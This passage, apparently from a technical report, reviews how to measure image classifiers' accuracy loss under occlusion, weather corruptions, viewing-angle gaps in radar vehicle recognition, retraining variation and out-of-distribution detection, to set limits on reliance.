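Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, tested the effect of the covering material. They took photographs of 196 categories of car, hid up to 90% of the picture behind irregular shapes, and filled the shapes with plain grey, smoke, foliage or rubble. Foliage and rubble harmed the performance of a classifier trained on unobstructed cars more than smoke or grey did. Maps of which pixels influenced the classifier showed that influence shifting from the car to the leaves. An occluder therefore removes information and adds a distraction, and a black rectangle probably tests mainly the loss of information. A test with grey or black patches is likely to underestimate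 the accuracy loss for a tank behind a hedge.

Their remedy uses a second program to mark regions unlike the clean reference pictures and paint them grey. The program also estimates how much of the picture is covered, and the system chooses a classifier tuned for that amount. This raised the area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion by 18.5 points over standard training on occluded pictures. The estimate could also give an operator a rough reading of occlusion in the field. However, it measures coverage of the whole picture, so a bush that fills a third of the frame counts as occlusion even if it hides none of the tank.

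### Current video models

The largest recent test of this kind uses video instead of still pictures. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open-weight models multiple-choice questions about short clips, such as whether the car carrying the camera stopped at a red light. A model can use other frames to make up for a bad one, or guess the right answer, so its accuracy losses may differ from those of a classifier that sees one picture.

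The simulated part has 32,523 questions and 12 corruptions. Each model answered the same questions about a clean clip and its corrupted version, and the loss is the difference in accuracy. Some results, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Corruption | Average loss | Range across the 23 models |
|---|---|---|
| Partly obscured glass | 20.1 | 15.3–24.2 |
| Defocus | 14.1 | 10.8–19.4 |
| Water on the lens | 10.6 | 7.7–12.7 |
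| Snow | 9.5 | 6.4–11.9 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 5.0–12.6 |
| Bit errors | 4.4 | 2.9–6.4 |

Obscured glass was the worst corruption for all 23 models, and defocus was second worst for 22 of them. This doesn't show that a dirty windscreen is more dangerous than fog. He et al. used a single fixed setting for each corruption, so there is no degradation curve, and thicker fog might have been the worst. They also applied the weather corruptions to driving clips and the others to clips of daily life. Their simulated snow falls but never settles on the road.

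When the glass was obscured, accuracy fell by 27.1 points on the most basic questions and 14.0 on the most demanding. This is worrying because the basic questions include whether a pedestrian is present. Part of the gap may arise because the models already got more of the hard questions wrong on clean clips, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Increasing model size raised accuracy more reliably than it reduced the loss. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 0.8 to 2 billion parameters raised accuracy on spoiled clips from 56.0% to 63.8%, but the loss grew from 10.4 to 11.3 points. The loss shrank only at larger sizes, to 7.9 points at 27 billion.

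### When the training resembles the test

A classifier can do well in simulated fog because its developer trained it on something that looks like simulated fog. To make a model more robust, developers often use data augmentation, altering the training pictures at random by shifting them, recolouring them or adding noise. Even if the training leaves out the exact corruptions used in the test, the test can be unfair because the alterations resemble those corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a picture improved accuracy under motion blur, because the overlay looks like a blur.

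They measured this resemblance by passing clean and altered pictures through a network and recording how much each alteration changed the network's internal features. They then calculated the distance from each corruption to the nearest training alteration. They tried 512 combinations of alterations on small pictures. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so models trained on similar alterations generally did better.

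Mintun and colleagues tested whether the gains would carry over to new corruptions. They built 30, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary model performed about equally well on both tests.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (adds patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
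| AugMix (mixes several alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |

The two augmentation methods look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's gain over ordinary training shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix keeps more than half of its gain. A tester can check for such shrinkage by adding a few corruptions that look nothing like the developer's augmentations, but only if the developer discloses what those were.

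Even the developer of a model trained on pictures from the web may not know whether it saw a test's distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and weather as ImageNet-C. They then built six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, and tested 58 models. Scores levelled off near the top on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new test. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people who took the new test in a laboratory.

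Training a classifier on fog is reasonable if it will be used in fog. Its high score may be sound for that kind of fog, and a poor score on pictures made of tiles would be no reason to avoid using it on a foggy coast. But it is a mistake to treat the fog score as evidence that the classifier is robust in general and extend the limit on reliance to dust or glare that nobody tested.

### Severity without a unit

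Different programs can give the same severity level to different amounts of damage, as the comparison of two versions of Gaussian blur showed. Scales for generated pictures have a similar problem. CNS-Bench's scale multiplies an add-on's parameters, but an automatic measure of how strongly the snow, fog or style showed rose in only 73% of the half-point steps, so a "scale 2" picture may show no more snow than its "scale 1.5" version. Li and colleagues set their levels by difficulty, tuning the hardest until either people or one particular model did no better than chance. That works well for comparing models, but "level 3" then roughly describes how hard the pictures are for that model, which an operator can't judge by looking out of a window.

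The warning sign is a severity that nobody can restate in metres, lux or seconds of exposure. Fog shows what a better scale might look like. Visibility is commonly defined so that about 5% of an object's contrast survives at that distance. In even fog, the share that survives at distance d is then

exp(−3d / V)

where V is the visibility. A tank 500 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast when visibility is 2 kilometres and 22% when it is 1 kilometre. A tester who knows the distance to everything in the picture can simulate fog on this scale, and an operator can compare the result with a weather report. Ordinary web photographs rarely come with distances, which is one reason to start from recordings made with the system's own sensors.

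### When the label no longer holds

At high severities, the object can vanish from the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe ImageNet-C's corruptions as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". In generated pictures, the generator may never have drawn the object. Dünkel and colleagues had people check pictures with added snow or cartoon style. At each scale, they started with 2,966 pictures that had shown their class before the change. At scale 1.5, 2,740 still showed it, but at scale 2.5 only 2,110 (71%) did. A classifier that never made a mistake would therefore have scored about 71% against the original labels at scale 2.5.

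An automatic filter removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class, along with 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter wrongly removed 36% of the good ones. These tended to be hard to classify, so removing them made the classifier look more robust than it was.

A generated picture with no dog in it should clearly be removed. A photograph spoiled by fog is different, because a tank hidden by the fog is still there and the classifier has still missed it. Suppose people can recognise the tank in 700 of 1,000 foggy pictures, and the classifier gets 630 of those right and all the others wrong. Its accuracy is 90% on the recognisable pictures and 63% on all of them. The 90% is a fair measure of the classifier's skill, but if it will be used in that fog, the limit should be based on the 63%. The easiest way to check how many pictures are recognisable is to show people a sample from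 each severity and record how many they can label.

### Averages that hide one bad condition

A benchmark's average accuracy can look acceptable even when accuracy under one condition is very low. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested versions of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, that process fewer image pieces to save computation. At severity 5 of ImageNet-3DCC, a suite of 12 corruptions, one version averaged 42.2% accuracy but scored 15.5% under bit errors. Leaving out bit errors would have raised the average by only 2.4 points, to 44.6%. A wide gap between the average and the minimum reveals the problem, but readers can see it only if the tester publishes the minimum.

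Bit errors were the mildest of the twelve corruptions in GRAPE-Bench. One of the two tests damaged still pictures and the other damaged compressed video, where a model can often recover the information it needs from the undamaged frames. "Tolerates bit errors" would therefore be a reasonable summary of one test but badly wrong for the other. A limit that mentions bit errors has to state how many there were, in what kind of file, and how accurate the classifier was under them.

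## Measuring the loss on data collected in real conditions

The direct way to check a limit based on simulated fog is to run the classifier on images taken in real fog. These images take longer to collect than simulated ones, and they are harder to interpret because real fog rarely occurs without some other change in conditions.

### Collecting and splitting the data

The clearest design keeps the objects the same and changes only the condition. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a radar dataset built roughly this way. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle from four downward angles in a city, at a factory and on sandstone. It also imaged 11 of the types in woodland and on bare soil. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months annotating them, and the whole project took nearly two years.

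Splitting existing data costs much less than collecting new data. If a hospital recorded which scanner took each image, a tester can train the classifier on images from some scanners and test it on images from another. WILDS, a collection of datasets for research on distribution shift, includes splits of this kind, such as tissue slides divided by hospital. The method works only for recorded conditions, so it is useful to log the weather and camera settings from the start, even if nobody yet plans to test their effects.

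With either design, the tester should keep the amount of training data fixed. Suppose one model trains on 5,000 clear images and another on the same 5,000 plus 5,000 foggy ones. If the second model does better in fog, it may be because it trained on foggy images or because it trained on more images. Training it on 2,500 of each instead rules out the second explanation.

The tester also has to keep near-duplicates of training images out of the test set. Two radar images of the same parked truck taken from directions a few degrees apart are nearly identical. A random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model can then score well by memorizing that truck on that patch of ground. It is safer to keep all images from the same flight, day or site on one side of the split.

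### MSTAR's standard and extended conditions

Radar researchers studied changed conditions long before deep learning. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from radio echoes collected along an aircraft's path. It works at night and through cloud, so darkness and fog matter less than the viewing angle, the surroundings and the state of the vehicle being imaged.

In the 1990s, the US military's Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR) divided its tests into "standard" and "extended" operating conditions. In the standard test, a model is trained on ten types of military vehicle seen at a depression angle (how far below the horizontal the radar points) of 17 degrees and tested at 15 degrees. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes the harder extended conditions, which include other viewing angles, moved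 parts, different equipment, partly hidden vehicles and differences between vehicles of the same type.

Even small changes to a tank can alter its radar signature. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, lists open hatches, fuel drums and toolboxes as examples. Dudgeon also warns that running an algorithm over large datasets may give no insight into how it will perform in a situation the data don't contain. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, split performance into accuracy, robustness, extensibility and utility so that evaluators would have to consider how the test data relate to the training data. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, reviewed three years of independent evaluations in the MSTAR programme.

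Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of the studies of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) target recognition still rely on the public MSTAR dataset, and deep networks now score close to 99% on its standard test. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the benchmark is close to saturation, but that models trained under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones.

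### Removing the vehicle from the picture

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tests whether a network that scores 99% is recognising the vehicles. One network was trained and tested on whole images, a second saw only the background because a black square covered the vehicle in every image, and a third saw only the square containing the vehicle. Each figure below is the average percent accuracy of three training runs.

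| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The network named the right vehicle in 73.3% of the MSTAR images even though the square hid the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter. A likely reason is that each vehicle stayed parked while the aircraft passed, so the patch of grass around it identifies it, but the details of the collection aren't public.

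ATRNet-STAR was meant to be harder, but its standard test has the same weakness. That test splits the images 70/30 at random, so near-duplicates almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets. To check that the position of the black square wasn't revealing the class, Shaya trained another network on the outline of the mask alone. It scored 5.2%, slightly above chance and far below 63.3%.

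The background-only control weakens the 99.1% score as evidence that the network recognises tanks and trucks, because it shows that the score is also consistent with a network that mostly recognises fields. The control doesn't prove that the whole-image network uses the background, because it measures what a different network can do with the background alone. The vehicle-only network shows that the vehicle alone would have been enough to classify the images.

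An older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, comes closer to measuring which parts of an image one trained network uses. Blanking out the ground at test time cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and blanking out the vehicle cut it to 27%. The network evidently used both, but some of the loss may have come from the blank areas, which were absent from its training data.

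The networks in the last two rows of the table were trained on sandstone and bare soil, then tested in the city, the factory and the woodland. In these new scenes, the whole-image network's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Showing only the vehicle raised accuracy there to 30.8%, so the background that had helped before was now misleading.

But the background explains only a small part of the fall. The vehicle-only network also lost 64 points, from 94.7% to 30.8%, so something else must cause most of the loss. Buildings and trees in the new scenes can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes on top of it. About two thirds of a typical vehicle-only image is also still background, because the square is 80 pixels wide and the median vehicle's frame is 45 by 45. Cropping the images more tightly might gain a few points, but the classifier would probably still be wrong most of the time.

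Training on more radar data didn't solve the problem either. SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, while Shaya's main network, ConvNeXt-Small, was pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two tied at 99.1% on MSTAR and scored within half a point of each other on ATRNet-STAR's standard test. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 5.9 points higher on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes it scored lower, at 16.8% against ConvNeXt-Small's 22.8%. Shaya suggests that pretraining taught SARATR-X to model terrain well, which helps only while the terrain stays the same.

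The ranking of the two models in new scenes is less certain. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite order, with SARATR-X at 19.5% accuracy and a ConvNeXt at 16.5%, so the ranking depends on the details of training. The best of their ten methods reached 33.6%. Any of these accuracies would be too low to justify reliance in new scenes at almost any tolerance, and the standard scores did not indicate this.

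### Distance from the nearest training angle

Shaya also measured how accuracy falls when the radar points down at an angle that was not in the training data. ATRNet-STAR has images at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every possible selection of one, two or three of these angles and tested them at the angles left out. Each network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles, so networks trained on more angles did not get more images.

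| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57% | 36.7–72.5% |
| 30° | 39% | 29.7–47.4% |
| 45° | 26% | 22.4–29.7% |

This curve shows how accuracy degrades with depression angle, measured in degrees. An aircraft's crew knows the depression angle but would not know that an image was at "blur level 3". A limit could therefore require that an image go to an analyst whenever its depression angle is too far from the nearest training angle, as Shaya proposes.

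A sensible limit would name both the training angle and the angle in use, because the gap between them is too crude a measure by itself. Networks trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, or the reverse, scored 71–72%. The best result at 60 degrees was only 41.6%, from a network trained at 45, although the gap was again 15 degrees.

These results also don't show how small the gap between training and test angles has to be. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle, so at a tolerance of 20% they would pass with no gap and fail with every gap tested, and the dataset has no smaller gaps. MSTAR's standard test has a gap of two degrees and gives 99%, but it has ten types of vehicle instead of 40, and its training and test images share backgrounds, which makes the task easier. Somebody would have to collect data at 20 and 25 degrees to find out where accuracy begins to fall steeply.

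More training angles didn't help when the amount of data stayed the same. At a gap of 15 degrees between training and test angles, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. A network trained at 30 degrees was 71.0% accurate at 45 degrees. Replacing half its training images with images taken at 15 degrees reduced that to 63.9%, because fewer images then came from the most useful angle.

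More data might have changed this, and the benchmark by Liu and colleagues gives a rough check. Their ConvNeXt trained on 24,361 images at 15 degrees, nearly three times as many as Shaya's. It scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 and 21.3% at 60, while Shaya's scored 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4%. The training recipes and test images also differed, but the extra data seems to have helped at 30 degrees and not at 60.

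### Gaps in part of the library

Military users compare radar images with a library of known vehicles. The library is usually incomplete, and may show a new vehicle from only one angle. Images of other vehicles from a missing angle could plausibly help the network, since they show how that angle changes a vehicle's appearance.

Shaya trained networks on 30 types of vehicle at two angles and on ten other types at only one of those angles, then tested the networks on all 40 types at the angle missing for the ten. Shaya rotated the groups so that each type was left out of training at that angle once.

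| Only training angle for the missing types | Test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types | Accuracy on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

At the widest gap, the network assigned 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles to one of the 30 types it had seen at 60 degrees. It had apparently learned to classify anything viewed from that angle as one of those 30.

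An overall score would hide this loss. If all 40 types are equally common, average accuracy in the last row is (30 × 68.6 + 10 × 9.0) / 40, or about 54%. Filling most of the library would therefore raise average accuracy from 22% to 54%, even though accuracy on the ten missing types fell by more than half. The limit should be set separately for each type of vehicle, or at least exclude types that have no images near the angle in use. But nobody knows an unidentified vehicle's type in advance. An answer of "truck A" from 60 degrees may be a truck B that the library lacks at that angle, so missing images of one type make every answer at that angle less reliable.

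Shaya describes these errors as "confident", but the experiment counted which class the network chose and did not measure how high it scored that class. A threshold on the score might still catch some of the errors.

### Whether simulated losses predict real ones

Most testers can't spend two years collecting field data with a drone, so it matters whether simulation can replace that data. To find out, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Their real test sets included ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household and other objects in a variety of settings.

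They first separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. A model that is better on the standard test is usually better on the new one too. On ImageNetV2 this relation was almost perfect for ordinary models, so Taori and colleagues drew a trend line through them and measured how far each model lay above or below it:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy the trend predicts

In an invented example, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If the trend predicts new-data scores of 70% for A and 82% for B, their effective robustness, the actual score minus the predicted one, is +5 and −6 points. A is more robust by this measure, but B is the better choice for that setting because it is slightly more accurate on the new data. Setting a limit on reliance requires only the chosen model's accuracy on the new data, 75% for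 A or 76% for B.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on simulated corruptions hardly predicted effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped across several real test sets, and it helped little. In the best case, it cut the loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. These models date from 2020 or earlier, so current ones may lose different amounts of accuracy.

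The result is a good argument against treating ImageNet-C as a test of robustness in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether resistance to simulated fog carries over to real fog. ImageNetV2 isn't a set of foggy or noisy pictures, so a model could resist simulated and real fog equally well and still score no higher on ImageNetV2.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) compares simulated corruptions with real blur more directly. It reports that every technique that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on photographs that were blurry to begin with. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the collection as 1,000 pictures found by searching the photo site Flickr for the name of an object plus the word "blurry". The finding is encouraging, but it covers one kind of damage and compares only the direction of the improvements, not their size, so a tester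 can't use it to convert a loss in simulated blur into a loss in real blur.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. It compared their scores on ordinary street photographs with ImageNet-C's corruptions added at severity 3 to their scores on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

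| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation between the models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That seems too generous for anyone setting a limit for one condition. Simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well, although it doesn't look much like real snow. Simulated fog predicted performance in real fog badly, and less well than simulated frost did. A developer who ranked models by their scores in simulated fog could easily choose a poor one for a foggy road.

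Agnihotri and colleagues appear to disagree with Taori and colleagues partly because they correlated raw scores, so a model that is better at everything raises the correlation. Taori and colleagues first removed that effect.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores would not be enough to set the limit. If every model lost five points in simulated snow and 25 in real snow, both sets of scores would rank the models identically, but a limit based on the simulation would be wrong by 20 points. CNS-Bench's generated weather may have had this fault.

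A reasonable compromise is to use simulation to estimate how accuracy changes as conditions worsen, and real images to check the estimates. Suppose the classifier's accuracy at a visibility of one kilometre is 85% in simulated fog but 70% on a few hundred real images. The limit should then be based on the 70%, and the tester should distrust the simulated results at other fog densities until real images have confirmed them at a second density.

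### Equal test scores and unequal losses

Each measurement described so far applies to one trained model. Developers retrain often, as Maven's contractors did for Russian tanks, so a degradation curve would be more useful if it also applied to the next version whenever the ordinary test score stayed the same.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that it may not. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same pictures with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as a network's starting values. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model, that differed only in how their final training began. The table gives average percent accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at severity 5.

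| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies score nearly the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones, the spread among the ResNet-50s is more than twenty times as large, so one copy might score 17% and another 22%. Scores on ordinary pictures barely helped predict which copies would do well on which corruption. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere.

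How much retraining matters depends on the condition. The ResNet-50s' average accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only a fraction of a percentage point, too little to change most limits on reliance. But two copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet's pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. A retrained model can therefore have the same average accuracy as the old one but misclassify pictures that the old one got right. A user who has learned from experience which pictures the model tends to get wrong would have to learn this again.

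External validation means testing a medical model on patients, hospitals or equipment that played no part in its training. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random start of the last stage of training. They then tested the versions on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

The versions differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and smaller sets produce more scatter. But a statistical test showed that sample size was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions also assigned similar probabilities of disease on the four familiar cameras but clearly different probabilities on the new one. A clinic that withholds low-scoring answers would have to choose its threshold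 again for the new camera and after each retraining.

A similar test with skin photographs gave less clear results. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than on the whole test set. Chance was an unlikely explanation for the extra variation on one type (798 images, p = 0.03) but could easily have produced it on another (437 images, p = 0.29).

Seed effects also make it harder to say which of two models is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the statistics of medical-imaging comparisons and uses simulation to show how much more evidence a developer then needs to claim that one model outperforms another. To set a reliance limit, the tester should therefore measure the exact version that people will use, and repeat the tests under at least the most important conditions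 after every retraining, even if the overall score hasn't changed.

### Conditions that arrive together

Data collected in real conditions can mislead when two conditions always occur together. Suppose all of a drone unit's snowy images were taken on December afternoons, in poor light. The classifier scores 95% on clear summer days and 70% in the snow. The 25-point loss might come from the snow, the poor light or both, and no analysis of those images can separate the two effects. A limit that rules out only snow would still allow use at dusk in October, when accuracy may be just as low. A few dozen snowy images taken at noon would do more to separate the effects than another thousand from December afternoons.

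In ATRNet-STAR, too, several conditions change together. The drone imaged vehicles from directions 5 degrees apart in the city but 30 degrees apart on sandstone, so moving from the training scenes to the city changes the viewing directions as well as the surroundings. The factory images help to separate the two effects because they were also taken 30 degrees apart. Shaya's network scored 23.9% on them and 22.2% on the city images, so the finer steps are probably not the main cause of the loss.

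The radar band was also confounded with the scene, because the published city images use only one of the two bands. Liu and colleagues rightly left the city out of their test of a change of band. The problem with woodland is harder to fix, because woodland has 11 of the 40 vehicle types, so comparing it with the city also means comparing different sets of vehicles.

### Too little bad weather, and labels that fail in it

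The reasons people avoid collecting data in bad weather are also reasons to test in it. The ATRNet-STAR flights took place mostly at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, so the dataset can't be used to measure how heavy rain affects the radar or the ground under the vehicles. The shortage of bad-weather data matters even more for ordinary cameras.

A large number of images isn't always enough. A thousand frames from one snowstorm show one depth of snow, one kind of cloud and perhaps six parked vehicles, so they are much closer to one test of snow than to a thousand. A buyer would learn more from two hundred images taken over ten snowy days. Testers should report how many separate storms, days and vehicles the images cover, and spread a small budget over as many of these as they can.

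Bad conditions also make images harder to label. Zhou and colleagues note that annotators miss or mislabel targets when vehicles are hidden, echoes are weak or objects overlap. Liu and colleagues couldn't label some heavily hidden vehicles, so those vehicles are missing from the test. Their absence probably makes accuracy in cluttered scenes look better than it is, just as leaving unrecognisable pictures out of a fog test does.

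Wrong labels can make the measured accuracy too low or too high. Suppose a classifier that separates tanks from trucks is right 80% of the time in snow, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The second term covers the cases where the classifier and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. But the mistakes may well be related. If a snow-covered truck looks like a tank to both the annotator and the classifier, the test counts their shared error as a correct answer. Enough of these errors would raise the measured accuracy above 80%.

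The best protection against labeling errors is to take the label from something other than the image being classified. Liu and colleagues used ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle had been parked, so a poor radar image didn't have to lead to a poor label. A drone unit could do the same by recording the positions of its own vehicles before it snows. This is seldom possible with enemy vehicles, so the tester may have to wait for a clearer view of the same place, or have two people label the snowy images independently and report how often the two disagree.

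## Inputs of a kind the classifier was never taught

A classifier that can only answer "tank" or "truck" gets every photograph of a combine harvester wrong. Its accuracy on harvesters is 0% in clear air, thin fog and thick fog, so a degradation curve would be flat at zero.

A tester can still measure how often the system recognises a harvester as unfamiliar and withholds its answer. Recognising such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most methods compute a score S(x) from the trained classifier without changing it, and the score should be higher for familiar inputs. The system accepts an input if S(x) reaches a threshold λ and otherwise flags it. The same scores can help the system withhold doubtful answers about known classes, but that is a separate task.

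### Three common scores

A classifier's last layer gives each class a number z, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016):

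S(x) = max p_c

The energy score uses the total size of the logits instead. (Energy itself has the opposite sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy.)

S(x) = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose an image of a tank gets logits of 8 for "tank" and 3 for "truck", while an image of a harvester gets 2 and −3. Softmax depends only on the difference between logits, so both images get a maximum probability of 99.3%. Their energy scores are 8.0 and 2.0, so a threshold of 5 would separate them. But another harvester image could also get logits of 8 and 3, and neither score would flag it.

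A third approach looks at the features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features φ(x) lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

S(x) = −min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training features spread around their averages. With a single feature, the formula squares the distance in standard deviations and makes the result negative. If trucks average 10 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 is three standard deviations away and scores −9, unless another class is nearer.

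### What the published figures measure

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random novel one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S(known) > S(novel)) + ½ P(S(known) = S(novel))

A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) describes performance at a single threshold. The tester sets the threshold λ so that 95% of known inputs pass, then reports the share of novel inputs that also pass, which is the detector's miss rate.

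These definitions count known inputs as "positive". *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that some papers count novel inputs as positive instead. In those papers, FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of novel ones. A buyer comparing two products needs to check which definition each seller used.

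A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs, because AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine. One detector, ViM, had an AUROC of 93.6% on non-food items among food. It still missed 32% of those items when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the good food, and 57% when it was set to accept 99%.

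### Near and far novelty

OpenOOD, the most widely used benchmark, separates near novelty from far novelty. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near novelty as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance. For a tank recogniser, an unfamiliar armoured vehicle would be near novelty and a cloud would be far novelty.

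Maximum softmax probability does badly on both near and far novelty when ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the known ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that it missed 65.7% of near novelty and 51.5% of far novelty with a ResNet-50, and 81.9% and 51.7% with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer.

Stronger models and newer scores do much better on some kinds of novel input. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a classifier with 91.5% accuracy on ImageNet's known classes. The table gives the lowest miss rate among the 21 on each set.

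| Novel images | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist (far) | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, assorted objects (far) | 5.8% |
| NINCO, hand-checked objects (near) | 16.9% |
| Textures (far) | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well a detector would perform in use, because the best one differs from row to row and a user has to pick one beforehand. But some of the older sets contain images of known classes, and a detector that rightly accepts one is scored as having missed it. This may partly explain why Textures, nominally far from the training classes, looks harder than NINCO.

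The last row is a deliberately hard case. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". The original annotators had mistaken these pictures for known classes, so the 65% miss rate on them is a poor estimate for unfamiliar inputs in general. It does show that a classifier can miss many unfamiliar inputs that resemble known classes.

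Food sorting is a more realistic test. Krumpl and colleagues photographed 3.1 million items in free fall and tested 22 detectors. GRAM, which uses the network's intermediate layers, performed best on average across four sorting tasks and two types of network.

| Novel items | GRAM, accepting 95% of good items | GRAM, accepting 99% | Maximum softmax, accepting 95% | Maximum softmax, accepting 99% |
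|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods (near) | 35.7% missed | 54.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% |
| Non-food, such as glass and stones (far) | 19.8% | 36.9% | 60.7% | 82.5% |
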